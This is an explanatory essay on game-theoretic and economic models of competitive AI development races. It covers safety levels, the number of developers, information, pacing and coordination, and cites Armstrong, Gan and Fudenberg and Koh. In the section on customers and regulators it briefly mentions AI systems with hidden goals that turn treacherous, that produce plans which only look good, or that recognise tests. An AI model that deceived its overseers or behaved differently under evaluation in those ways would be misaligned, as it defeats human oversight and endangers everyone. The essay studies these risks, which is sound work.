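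A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If a rival's AI succeeds, the payoff is 1 − e, where e stands for enmity and lies between 0 and 1. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, while at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The value of μ determines how much a team can improve its chance of winning by skipping precautions. Skipping all of them adds at most 1 to a team's score. If μ = 10, the teams' capabilities usually differ by more than that, so skipping precautions seldom changes who wins. If μ = 0.1, precautions affect the result far more than capability does, and a team that takes many of them will almost certainly lose.

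The teams settle at a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team gains by changing its own choice alone. Suppose there are two teams, with μ = 1 and e = 1, and neither knows its own capability or the other's. If both choose complete safety, each wins half the time and expects a payoff of 0.5. But if one cuts its safety to 0.82, it wins two races in three. Its expected payoff rises to 0.54 and the other's falls to 0.33. The other team's best reply is to cut its own safety to 0.70. The first team then does best at 0.62, the second at 0.57, and so on until both safety levels approach 0.5.

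Neither team gains by changing its safety level alone. If one raised its safety to 0.6, its chance of winning would fall from 50% to 40.5%, and its payoff from 0.25 to about 0.243. If it lowered its safety to 0.4, it would win more often but cause more disasters, and its payoff would fall to about 0.238. Yet each team's expected payoff is only half what it would be if both chose complete safety. Both would gain from an agreement, but each would gain by breaking it if the other kept to it.

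This is much like a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by defecting no matter what the other does. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes the usual case for racing in these terms but disputes that real developers or countries would be better off racing.

The general result follows from the same reasoning. Suppose all n teams have chosen safety s, and one team lowers its own safety by a tiny amount ε (epsilon). Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s to it on average, and losing is worth s(1 − e), so the difference is se. The team's expected gain is therefore εse/μ. But it would have won with probability 1/n anyway, and its AI is now more likely to cause a disaster by ε, so its expected loss is ε/n. At the equilibrium, the gain and the loss are equal:

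se/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(en)

Safety can't exceed 1, so all teams choose complete safety if μ is at least en. Otherwise the risk of disaster is 1 − μ/(en). Adding teams makes each one less careful, because a team that is less likely to win has less to lose from making its own victory more dangerous.

The teams behave differently if they know more. If each knows its own capability x but not anyone else's, its safety is x/(en − e + 1), again up to 1, so weaker teams take fewer precautions. If everyone knows everyone's capability, only the gap Δ (delta) between the best two teams matters, and the leader's safety is Δ/e, up to 1.

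For example, if the gap is 0.4 and enmity is 0.5, the leader can choose a safety level of 0.8. The second team could overtake it only by cutting its own safety level to just under 0.4, for an expected payoff of about 0.4. Letting the leader win also gives the second team an expected payoff of 0.4 (0.8 × 0.5), so it has no reason to overtake. If the leader's safety level were any higher, the second team would gain by overtaking.

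The formulas give these risks of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity (e) | μ | No information | Own capability only | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 10 | 0% | 1.3% | 10% |
| 5 | 1 | 10 | 0% | 0.5% | 22% |

Nobody has measured μ or e for actual developers, so the table is more useful for seeing what raises or lowers the risk than for forecasting it. Less enmity always reduces the risk, for example. With two teams and μ = 1, halving enmity removes the risk entirely if the teams know nothing, and reduces it somewhat in the other two cases. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, which models states deciding whether to use a risky technology, similarly finds that when rivals are only moderately hostile, the state that is behind does not use the technology unless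 it catches up.

### Why more information can raise the risk

A team that knows nothing about its capability has to choose the same level of safety whatever that capability turns out to be. With two teams and μ = e = 1, it chooses 0.5. Once it learns that its capability is x, it chooses x/2. A team with the highest possible capability therefore still chooses 0.5, and all the others choose less. The winner has a capability of two-thirds on average, so its average safety is one-third and the risk of disaster is 67%.

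If every team knows every team's capability, the danger comes from close races. A leader that knows it is far ahead can take its time, but one that knows a rival is just behind has to cut its precautions nearly to nothing. When enmity is at its maximum, as in most of the table, this shared knowledge is at least as dangerous as each team knowing only its own capability. When enmity is lower (e = 0.5) and μ = 1, it is less dangerous, because the second team minds losing less and so the leader can be safe with a smaller lead.

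Adding teams usually raises the risk, but it can lower it if each team knows only its own capability and μ is large. Then only weak teams take risks, and a weak team can win only if all the others are weak too. That is less likely with five teams than with two, so when μ = 10 the risk falls from 1.3% to 0.5%. At maximum enmity, adding teams lowers the risk only when μ is above about 7.3, where the risk is already under 3%. If everyone knows everyone's capability, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 10% to 22%, because the best two teams are more likely to be close together.

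Armstrong and colleagues thought that AI researchers in 2013 knew almost nothing about where they stood in the race, because they knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build or which approach would work. Developers now publish their models' scores on common tests, so each has a fair idea of how it compares with its rivals, except for what they have not released. This is closer to the case in which everyone knows everyone's capability, which is most dangerous when the leaders are nearly level.

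### How much depends on the assumptions?

In the 2013 model, the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues changed this so that a higher score only makes winning more likely. They call a race more decisive if a small lead makes a larger difference to the chance of winning. In a less decisive race, luck matters more and cutting corners gains less, so states generally take more care. Decisiveness also affects whether it is safer for states to know each other's capabilities. In one of their examples, with enmity at 0.9, this knowledge makes the race safer until a lead of 0.1 gives roughly a 65% chance of winning. In more decisive races, it makes the race more dangerous.

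The missile race of the 1950s illustrates how ignorance can be dangerous. Soviet leaders exaggerated how many long-range missiles they had, and the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States hurried to catch up. In 1961 it learned that the Soviet Union had only 4 of these missiles, compared with its own 40. Better information might have slowed this race down. But the example is about how fast a country built weapons, and is weaker evidence about how many precautions it took.

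There may not be a single winner. An article in Lawfare argues that competition in AI has no finish line, that rivals quickly copy the leader's discoveries, and that being first does not secure the market because AI products have few network effects (the advantage a product gains from having many users). This would make winning less valuable than it is in the model. But a faster team can still earn more without a final prize. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), two teams sell AI products in every round of a long race and share the income in proportion to their speed. A team that skips precautions and so works 1.5 times as fast gets 60% of the income each round. The case for a single winner is strongest if an intelligence explosion turns a small lead into a very large one.

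The 2013 model also leaves out the danger from the teams that lose. If a developer in second place could cause a catastrophe too, each team's precautions would protect against only part of the danger, so it would take fewer of them. Emery-Xu and colleagues count the loser's safety as well as the winner's. Their result implies that if two teams know nothing, μ = e = 1, and both teams' safety counts equally, each team chooses a safety of 0.25 instead of 0.5, which raises the risk from 50% to 75%.

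It also matters who a disaster would harm. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that every team in the 2013 model gets zero after a disaster, so the harm is the same for all. In *To regulate or not* (2019), the risk falls only on the team that ignored safety. That is a reasonable assumption for a product whose failure ruins its maker, but it poorly describes a superintelligence that nobody can control. Gan assumes that a catastrophe at any developer destroys what all of them have at stake.

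In the 2013 model, a team can become safer only by slowing down. Real developers can also raise more money for safety work, or take computers away from customers instead of capability research. According to the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, which describes the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, more resources can sometimes make firms safer when there are only a few of them. The 2013 model therefore exaggerates the conflict between speed and safety where money can solve the problem. It is closer to the truth for checks that take several months however much a developer spends.

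Another unrealistic assumption is that each team knows exactly how risky its own project is. Developers disagree about the risk, and the one that thinks it is lowest will tend to go fastest. The leader is therefore more likely than the others to have underestimated the danger, and it may take fewer precautions than even a selfish developer would want. Better evidence of danger might correct this mistake. But in the model that the University of Chicago describes, firms may keep racing even when they expect success to do more harm than good. A firm that drops out is still exposed to a catastrophe caused by another firm, so it may as well try to win.

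The finding about information depends most on the assumption that teams choose their safety once and never respond to each other. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that keep advancing until they decide to stop. If a firm can see at once that its rival has stopped, it can stop too, which limits how far the race goes. The race can go further if the news arrives late. Information generally makes this race safer, whereas it makes the race in the 2013 model more dangerous. The difference is that these firms learn what their rival is doing, rather than just how capable it is. The 2013 result is therefore a poor argument for secrecy, which Armstrong and colleagues said could make it harder for teams to trust each other and reach agreements.

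### Won't customers and regulators pay for control?

A more fundamental objection is that safety work can bring in revenue as well as cost money, because people want to buy AI they can control. A bank won't let an AI agent handle payments if the agent might move money without permission. A developer whose products caused serious harm would lose customers, face lawsuits and attract regulators' attention. If buyers prefer the more controllable product, a developer that neglects control will lose the race.

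Some alignment methods pay for themselves. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) notes that they can improve AI systems' capabilities, and suggests that training AI to comply with the law might bring an "alignment subsidy" instead of a tax. Developers would train models to follow instructions, for example, even if they didn't care about catastrophe, because it makes the models easier to sell. Competition could increase this kind of safety research.

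Customers pay for present products to be reliable, but controlling a far more capable system may require something else. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) distinguishes between harm from systems that are bad at their tasks and harm from systems that are very good at them but aim at the wrong thing. If an agent deletes the wrong file, its developer can fix the problem by making it better at understanding what the user wants. That makes the product safer for the customer, but it also makes the system more competent, and someone who worries that AI could take over might object to the improvement for that reason.

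Methods that work on current products may also stop working later. Developers often train a model by having people compare its answers and say which they prefer. This works as long as people can tell a good answer from a bad one. If a system's plans become too complicated for people to judge, this training could teach it to produce plans that only look good. Customers would have funded the method until then, but would have had little reason to fund its replacement in advance.

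Customers might not notice anything wrong, because a system with bad goals could be an excellent product until its treacherous turn. A developer that paid to look for hidden goals would have nothing extra to show customers unless it found some.

Regulators can ask for more than customers do. They could require research on hidden goals, for example, or forbid a release until the developer has good evidence that the system is safe. But they would need to know what counts as good evidence, and passing a test becomes weaker evidence as systems get better at recognising tests. Penalties imposed afterwards help with accidents that a company survives, but they are a weak deterrent against a catastrophe that may leave no court to impose them. Rules that apply to only one country's developers also leave rivals abroad free to go faster.

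The strength of this objection depends on how much the two kinds of work overlap. A tool that shows what is happening inside a model could help engineers fix an unreliable product and help researchers find a hidden goal. Customers will pay for much of the work needed for control if most of it is like that, but not if much of it has no use until systems are far more capable. Commercial success could even reduce the pressure to do the rest. Rendall and colleagues warn that apparent success in aligning earlier systems could make companies and governments complacent.

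## How large is the effect in economic models?

The 2013 race model has no dates, so it can't show how much time developers lose by racing. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, built a model in 2026 that can. In his model, three racing developers go through the takeoff period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that limits every developer's speed, the takeoff period lasts 69 months and the chance of catastrophe is about 6%.

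The 18 months and the 75% are inputs, not estimates or findings. Gan took them from another group's worked example and calculated what a common rule would change. Developers in this model give safety research the same share of their computing power in both cases, so racing does harm by leaving less time for that research.

### Time, knowledge and danger

At full speed, each developer uses 50% of its computing power for capability research, 45% for serving customers and 5% for safety research. Its total computing power doubles every six months, however the developer divides it. Quadrupling the computing power for capability research only doubles the pace of that research, but the research also speeds up as the models that help with it improve. At full speed, capability takes about 15 months to cover the first half of the takeoff period's range and only 3 more to cover the second.

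Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge that makes all later systems less dangerous. With a 5% share, a year of this research reduces the danger at every later stage to about 36% of what it would otherwise be.

The hazard is the rate at which a catastrophe occurs, given that it has not occurred yet. A hazard of 1% a month adds up to 12% over a year, which gives about an 11% chance of catastrophe. If the hazard adds up to H, the chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H), so a 75% chance corresponds to a total hazard of about 1.39.

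In Gan's model, part of the hazard comes from having a capable model in use, and it builds up month by month. The rest comes from training a more capable model whose properties nobody knows yet. This part depends on how far capability rises, not on how long the rise takes. Safety knowledge (S) reduces both:

hazard per month = (danger of having the model + danger per step × pace) × e^(−S)

A slower developer spends more months exposed to danger at each level of capability, but reaches each level knowing more about safety. Which effect is larger depends on how fast safety knowledge grows. Gan chose a rate at which a 12-month pause at the start would cut the risk from 75% to 40%, so the value of extra time is built into the model. If safety knowledge did not grow at all, going slower would only prolong the danger, and developers would have no reason to slow down even if they could coordinate.

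### Three reasons to hurry

Gan measures the benefit of delay by the "value of a month", which is how much the total hazard falls if every developer takes one month longer. Each developer weighs its share of that benefit against what it would lose by waiting.

Some of the cost is ordinary discounting, which a developer with no rivals would face too. Money that arrives later is worth less, and Gan puts the loss at 0.25% a month.

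The hazard externality is the part of the danger from a developer's speed that falls on others, so the developer doesn't take it into account. In the model, each of the three developers creates a third of the hazard but is exposed to all of it. If the total hazard would fall by three percentage points when all three wait a month, a developer that waits alone reduces it by one point. All three are safer by that amount, but the one that waited bears the whole loss from the delay.

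The third reason is the contest for commercial leadership. Arriving early improves a developer's odds of winning this prize but doesn't guarantee it. With three developers level, each has a one in three chance, and a developer a year ahead of two level rivals has a 55% chance. If a developer falls from level to a month behind, its chance drops from 33.3% to about 31.7%, a relative loss of about 5%. The prize makes up half of what the developer expects to earn, so the delay costs it about 2.5% of its expected earnings. A common rule removes this cost because it delays everyone equally and somebody still wins.

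A racing developer therefore loses 2.75% by waiting a month and gets a third of the benefit. It waits only if the total benefit is at least three times that loss, or about 8.3%. Under a rule that applies to all the developers, they wait whenever the benefit is above 0.25%. The table also shows the results when only one of the two competitive forces is present.

| Case | Value of a month that justifies waiting | Share for capability research | Takeoff period (months) | Chance of catastrophe |
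|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 8.3% | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Contest but no externality | 2.75% | 3.1% | 37 | 33% |
| Externality but no contest | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |

Racing raises the risk by 69 percentage points compared with the common rule. If Gan removes the contest first, the risk falls by 63 points, so the contest seems to explain 91% of the gap. If Gan removes the externality first, the contest seems to explain only 39%. The average is 65%. The order matters because the externality triples the other losses from waiting, so the contest and the externality each raise the risk more when the other is present.

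Gan repeated the exercise with a starting risk of 25%. The common rule then reduces the risk to 3.8%, and the contest explains 69% of the gap if it is removed first, 20% if it is removed second, and 44% on average. At this lower starting risk, the externality accounts for slightly more of the gap than the contest.

### How far to trust the numbers

The starting figures come from *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), a set of regulatory proposals from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. The group gave 18 months, 75% and three companies "for the sake of example" and stressed how uncertain it was. In its example, the risk fell to 40% under a system in which outside assessors judge each company's risk and the government caps it. Gan applied the same 40% to a different policy, a 12-month pause.

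Gan also assumed that racing developers put half their computing power into capability research, then calculated how strong the contest must be to make them choose that share. The calculated strength therefore covers whatever part of the choice discounting and the externality don't explain. Real developers might go this fast for other reasons, such as thinking the danger is small, but in the model their speed would still count as an effect of the contest.

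The method fails if the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months, because no strength of contest then leads developers to settle on 50%. The same total danger falls within fewer months, so a developer that hurries avoids more of it and delay is worth less. If Gan instead keeps the contest at its original strength, developers race even harder, putting 95% of their computing power into capability research when the takeoff period is 9 or 12 months.

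The method also fails if the starting risk is below about 12%, because discounting and the externality are then enough to push developers past 50% without any contest. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers give lower median risks, of 5% to 10%, but argues that the risk during a full-speed takeoff should be higher than these general estimates. Anyone who disagrees can still use the model to argue that developers would race, but not that the prize is the main cause.

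Longer takeoffs cause less trouble. If a takeoff would otherwise last 36 months, the common rule extends it to 84 months and reduces the risk from 75% to 4%.

The 69-month figure may be the least realistic. Over that time, computing power would grow almost 3,000-fold while developers used only 0.06% of it for capability research. It is hard to see why anyone would keep buying chips at that rate. If the common rule can delay the end of the takeoff period by at most 12 months, it reduces the risk only to 47%.

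A better-designed rule might make each month more useful. The developers in Gan's model choose one research share and keep it throughout, and the AI Futures Project points out that a constant share adds most of the extra time while capability is still fairly low. Time is more valuable near the end, when the danger is greater and more capable AI can help with safety research.

### Why more safety spending is a poor substitute for time

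If every developer has to give safety research 25% of its computing power instead of 5%, the risk from racing falls from 75% to 53.6%. If developers also have to follow a common rule on speed, the risk falls to 4.1%.

Extra computing power for safety has diminishing returns. Gan assumes that half of the original safety learning needs no dedicated computing power, and that the other half only doubles when its computing power quadruples. Raising safety's share of computing power from 5% to 25% therefore makes learning about 1.6 times as fast. By the end of a normal race at 5%, safety knowledge has reduced the hazard to about 21% of what it would be with no such knowledge. The hazard falls to 11% if the share is 25%, and to 0.3% after 69 months at 5%.

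The developers also respond to the extra safety by going faster. When there is less danger to avoid, a month's delay achieves less, so they raise capability research from 50% to 75%. If they had kept it at 50%, the risk would have fallen to about 46%. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh reach a similar conclusion with a different model, in which two firms can change their speed at any time. Racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety progress is almost as fast as development at full speed.

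Gan probably exaggerates this response. Giving 75% of computing power to capability research and 25% to safety leaves none for serving customers, and a real developer would soon run out of money. The model allows this split because it doesn't count income from customers during the takeoff period. Gan also makes safety learning depend on the share of computing power devoted to safety, not the amount. At full speed, a 5% share is eight times as much computing power at the end of the takeoff period as at the start, but it adds no more knowledge per month.

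Safety spending works better when no rivals can respond to it. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), Gan considers one regulated developer that diverts extra computing power from its customers to safety. Customers lose 11.5% of the value of the services they would have received during the takeoff period, and the risk falls from 75% to 51% with no delay to any new capability. This works best if the developer spends heavily on safety early, because early knowledge protects against everything that comes later.

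### The number of developers

With two developers instead of three, the takeoff period in Gan's model lasts about 28 months and the risk is 53%. With four or five, it lasts less than 15 months and the risk is 81%. A developer with more rivals gains more by getting ahead and bears a smaller share of the danger it creates. These figures assume that the total hazard at a given pace doesn't depend on the number of developers. If each new developer adds its own hazard instead, individual developers may slow down, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan tried.

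Each developer in Gan's model brings its own computing power. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues instead divide a fixed pool of resources among more firms, which separates the effect of splitting up the industry from the effect of adding computing power. Total spending on speed still rises, which leaves less for safety and makes any resulting superintelligence more likely to be catastrophic. Their firms choose how much to spend on safety, whereas Gan had to fix the share. Serving customers earns nothing in Gan's model, so developers free to choose would move all the computing power used for customers into safety. More competition leaves less time in Gan's model and a smaller safety budget in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model.

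In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, firms race towards an outcome they expect to be harmful only if the number of firms exceeds a critical level. Giving every firm more resources always brings the technology sooner, but it reduces the danger when the number of firms is below that level and increases the danger when it is above.

Competition has the opposite effect in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), which models companies that build products on a provider's AI. These companies compete on both safety and price, and they generally invest more in safety than they would if they maximized their joint profits. Competition also reduces their profits, which limits how much they can afford to invest. Unlike in the race models, customers here can reward the safer company, which is much harder when the danger is losing control of a superintelligence.

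### One careful developer, or full openness

When one of the three developers in Gan's model adopts the common rule's pace alone, the other two reduce capability research from 50% to 35%. They slow down a little because the careful developer has almost no chance of winning, so each of them already has about an even chance and gains slightly less from another month's lead. The risk falls to 57%, which is only 27% of the reduction that the common rule would achieve, because most of the risk comes from the two developers that are still racing.

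Rivals don't always respond this way. If the prize is small compared with what a developer keeps anyway, a little restraint by one developer makes the others speed up. But Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that if a firm can convincingly commit to moving more cautiously, its rivals should slow down, according to an article from the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026).

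In Gan's model, a promise by all three developers to go slowly would not last without enforcement. At the pace set by the common rule, another month of delay is worth only 0.25%, but a developer acting alone would need it to be worth 8.3% to justify waiting. Each would therefore gain by breaking the promise. For the same reason, Gan expects the White House accord of September 2026, which audits safety but doesn't limit speed, to leave the race as fast as before.

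Gan finds that complete openness would slow developers to the same pace as the common rule. If all of them published every capability finding immediately, none could get ahead, so the contest would disappear. The externality would disappear too, because each developer would weigh the time saved against the danger added in the same proportion as the group would. For example, when one of three developers does extra research, the shared technology advances a third as much as if all three had done so, which makes both the time saved and the danger added a third as large.

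Real openness would fall short of this. A developer that published its findings six months late would have a six-month head start, and one that kept some research secret would have a reason to race again. Gan also leaves out foreign rivals, who could use the published findings. The result also doesn't address Bostrom's concern that openness would bring more developers to the front of the race, because the number of developers in the model is fixed.

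### How much should society spend on safety?

Gan's common rule counts only what the developers would lose in a catastrophe. It leaves out everyone else's lives and what people would lose by waiting longer for the benefits of AI. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) first considers the value of the lives at risk. US government agencies value a life at about $10 million when they set safety rules, which implies that avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person. That is more than annual US GDP per person, which is about $85,000. Jones compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4% of GDP in response to a risk of death of roughly 0.3%.

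In Jones's main case, AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone within ten years. Spending could remove at most half of that risk, and spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. The case gives no weight to future generations. The best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which reduces the risk from 1% to 0.67%. The best share of GDP falls to 8.3% if the starting risk is 0.5%, and to 5.9% if spending can remove only a fifth of the risk. It rises to 29.5% if one future generation as large as the present one is counted.

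Jones also ran ten million simulations, varying the risk between 0% and 2% and the other assumptions over equally wide ranges. The best spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% of GDP in 65% of the runs. It was zero in 33%, mostly where the risk was low and spending did little to reduce it.

These percentages look too high given Jones's own assumptions. In the main case, spending a year's GDP costs each person about $85,000 and reduces the risk by a quarter of a percentage point. If a life is valued at $10 million, that reduction is worth $25,000 per person. The model seems to mix units, because it measures the value of a life in years of income but measures spending as a share of income over a ten-year period. If this were corrected, the main case would justify no spending.

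The value of a life is still a useful benchmark. By that measure, spending 1% of GDP for ten years, at a cost of about $8,500 per American, would be worthwhile if it reduced the risk of death by at least 0.085 percentage points. That is about a twelfth of Jones's 1% risk, and a much smaller fraction of the risks in Gan's scenarios. The spending would total almost $300 billion a year, more than El Louadi's projection for all spending on AI research and development in 2025. It is unknown whether that much money could reduce the risk by that amount, and Gan's results suggest that it would reduce the risk less if developers responded by going faster.

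Smaller projects are much easier to justify. One that lowered the risk by one in a million would be worth $10 to each American, or about $3.4 billion in total. But the developer that paid for it would receive almost none of that value.

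## When would rivals hold back of their own accord?

In Gan's model, a developer that has promised to go slowly gains by breaking its promise even if its rivals keep theirs. In other models, if a catastrophe is likely enough and bad enough, a developer may prefer to go slowly for as long as its rivals do. Nobody then has to force it to hold back, but it needs good reason to believe that its rivals are holding back too.

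### The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt

The 2013 race model resembles the prisoner's dilemma, which is named after a story about two suspects whom the police question separately. Each suspect gets a shorter sentence by confessing, whatever the other does, so both confess and spend longer in prison than if both had kept quiet.

In a stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only if both stay at their posts, but either can leave and catch a hare alone. Both prefer the stag, but a hunter who waits for it alone catches nothing. Each hunter therefore does best to do what they expect the other to do, so both staying and both leaving are Nash equilibria.

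Whether a race is a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt affects what it takes to stop it. In a prisoner's dilemma, a developer rushes even if it is certain its rival will hold back, so an agreement fails unless somebody punishes those who break it. In a stag hunt, a developer with that certainty holds back too. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) notes that the political scientist Robert Jervis used both games to analyse how rival states arm themselves.

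AI executives' public statements are consistent with either game. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. He replied "I think so", as Fudenberg and Koh recount, and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said he would prefer that. But a company in a prisoner's dilemma would also welcome a pause that bound everybody. A better test would be whether each company would stop if its rivals had already stopped and it was still free to continue.

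### How expectations can decide the outcome

Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was writing in a personal capacity, argued in March 2026 that assuming a prisoner's dilemma may make restraint look harder than it is. In his example, two countries could each rush to build superintelligence. The chance of extinction is 50% if you rush alone, 60% if your rival gets there first, and 10% if neither of you rushes.

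Your best choice also depends on how much you value the outcomes in which people survive. Suppose your own success is worth 1, the rival's success 0.5, a shared outcome 0.75 and extinction 0, and each side is equally likely to be first if both rush. If the rival rushes and you hold back, people survive 40% of the time, which is worth 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20 to you. If you rush too, your expected value is 0.50 when you arrive first and 0.20 when the rival does, for an average of 0.35. Against a patient rival, holding back is worth 0.9 × 0.75 = 0.675, more than the 0.5 × 1 = 0.50 you would expect from rushing.

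| | Rival rushes | Rival holds back |
|---|---|---|
| You rush | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| You hold back | 0.20 | 0.675 |

Your best choice is therefore to do whatever you expect the rival to do. If the rival sees its choices the same way, this is a stag hunt, in which both sides holding back and both sides racing are stable outcomes. Holding back is the better choice if you think the rival is more than 46% likely to do the same.

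If the shared outcome is worth only 0.5, holding back together gives each side 0.45. That is better than the 0.35 from a race but worse than the 0.50 from rushing alone, so each side rushes whatever the other does. With these numbers, the stag hunt becomes a prisoner's dilemma when the value of the shared outcome falls below about 0.56. A government that considers anything short of its own dominance little better than defeat could therefore be in a prisoner's dilemma even if it fully accepted the danger.

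If the shared outcome were worth less than about 0.39, both sides would prefer the race, so there would be no dilemma. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses a game that starts out this way. Two unsafe players do better than two safe ones until the risk accumulated over the race exceeds about 13%.

Carlsmith points out that predictions can be self-fulfilling in a stag hunt. If each side announces that the other will obviously rush, and prepares accordingly, both may turn out to be right. *Against racing to AGI* similarly argues that a country that races makes its opponents more likely to race, so it can't treat their speed as fixed when choosing its own.

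### Does a second project add to the danger?

A developer that drops out can still be harmed by a catastrophe its rival causes. This is a good reason to rush only if the developer's own project would add little danger. The project adds to the risk if it could fail when the rival's would have succeeded.

Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, uses a small model to show how much this matters. Two parties each decide whether to let AI start improving itself. A party that does so gains 1 and causes expected damage r to each party, including itself. If the dangers of the two projects add up, each party's expected damage is 2r when both go ahead. If the dangers overlap completely, because such projects either always end in disaster or never do, each party's expected damage is still r.

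| Damage (r) | Dangers add up | Dangers overlap completely |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | Both go ahead and both gain | Both go ahead and both gain |
| 0.75 | Prisoner's dilemma | Both go ahead and both gain |
| 1.5 | Neither goes ahead | Stag hunt |

When the dangers add up and r is 1.5, going ahead does a party more harm than good whatever the other does, so self-interest alone prevents the race. When the dangers overlap completely, going ahead is still a bad idea if the other party holds back. But if the other goes ahead, a second project adds no damage, so the party gains by joining in. Conitzer thinks the real situation is probably somewhere in between. If a second project added half as much danger as the first, r would have to exceed 2 for holding back to be the best response to a rival that had gone ahead.

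Conitzer compares the overlapping case to two neighbours sharing a house whose builder may have used extremely flammable materials. If so, one candle on either side will burn down the whole house. Someone who would never light a candle if they lived there alone might still light one after the neighbour had, because holding back would not save the house. It seems strange that two people would end up in this situation, and Conitzer's best explanation is habit. The neighbours used to light tiny candles, which did no harm, and they kept lighting candles when the shops had only large ones. AI developers may likewise expect each other to keep pushing ahead because they did so when their systems were weaker.

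### Pacing without an agreement

In these small games, each side chooses once. Real developers can watch each other and change speed, so they can reward restraint and respond when it ends. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh study two firms that can do this at any moment. Each firm picks a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (racing). A safety threshold, which represents progress in alignment research or in society's preparations, rises at a fixed speed g, slower than racing.

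There is no danger while the more advanced firm stays at or below the threshold. Above it, a catastrophe could happen at any time, and the hazard can grow as the firm moves further ahead of safety. A catastrophe permanently ends both firms' profits. Until then, a firm's profits grow at a rate α (alpha) if it races and shrink at a smaller rate β (beta) if its rival races.

The model compares racing, in which both firms always go at full speed, with pacing, in which they move along the threshold together. If one firm falls behind while pacing, it races to catch up, and the leader slows down for it if that benefits the leader. Which strategy is an equilibrium depends on the hazard the firms would face by racing. Below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium but permanent pacing is not. Above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium but racing is not. Between those limits, both are equilibria.

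For example, suppose racing raises a firm's profits by 20% a year, a racing rival lowers them by 10%, and the hazard is the same at any distance above the threshold. The limits are then as follows.

| Speed of safety progress (g) | Only racing | Racing or pacing | Only pacing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of full speed | Hazard below 5% a year | 5% to 10% | Above 10% |
| Three-quarters of full speed | Below 2.5% | 2.5% to 5% | Above 5% |

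When g is a half, two firms that race together instead of pacing gain an extra 5% a year in profits, which is half the difference between 20% and 10%. If the hazard is lower than that, both firms prefer to race. The upper limit is higher because it applies to a leader whose rival will race regardless. By slowing down, the leader gives up 10% a year in growth and gains safety only until the rival overtakes it. If the hazard is above the upper limit, slowing down is still worthwhile for the leader.

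The firms in this model care only about their own profits. They would race at a 4% annual risk of catastrophe, although this adds up to about a one in three chance over ten years.

In the middle range, both firms would be better off pacing, but neither can bring this about by slowing down alone. In one of the paper's examples, a firm with a small lead waits for its rival to catch up. If the rival then starts pacing too, both are permanently safe, but if it keeps racing, the leader ends up about 1.5% worse off than if it had never slowed down. This small loss is enough to keep firms racing if they expect the race to continue.

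Pacing may also come too late. In this model, an existing system stays dangerous until safety catches up with it, so a leader already far above the threshold would have to pause for a long time, losing growth and remaining in danger throughout. Beyond some distance above the threshold, the leader therefore prefers to keep racing.

### Why faster safety progress may not end the race

As the table shows, faster safety progress lowers both limits. When safety progresses quickly, firms have less to gain by getting ahead of it. If the hazard jumps to a fixed level as soon as firms cross the threshold, fast enough safety progress removes the racing equilibrium.

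If the hazard instead starts at zero and rises in proportion to the distance above the threshold, racing can remain an equilibrium at any rate of safety progress. Racing firms pull away from a fast-moving threshold more slowly, so they spend longer at distances where the danger is small. Faster safety progress therefore reduces both the danger of racing and the reward for it. With the profit figures above and a discount rate of 20% a year, racing is an equilibrium at every rate of safety progress if each year of full-speed development beyond the threshold adds less than two percentage points to the yearly hazard. Better safety research would still make pacing easier to sustain in this case, but firms that expected each other to race would have no reason to stop.

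### What hidden progress does to pacing

A developer uses its newest models internally before releasing them, so its rivals may not know how far it has got. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* includes a version of the game where each firm sees its rival's progress only after a fixed delay. Pacing then depends on a threat. Each firm goes slowly until it sees the other speed up, and races from then on.

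A long delay in detection weakens the threat. If safety moves at half of full speed and a firm races in secret for a year, the firm is half a year ahead by the time its rival finds out. The rival can't go faster than full speed, so it never closes the gap. With the same illustrative profits and discount rate, and a constant hazard of 5.5% a year, pacing fails if firms can hide their progress for more than about eight months. At 6% the limit is about 17 months, and at 7% it is just over three years. Above 10%, pacing works however long the delay, because firms would rather stay on the threshold even if nobody could detect them leaving it.

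Firms could shorten the delay by letting outside evaluators see their unreleased models, provided that rivals trusted the evaluators' reports.

### A moratorium out of self-interest

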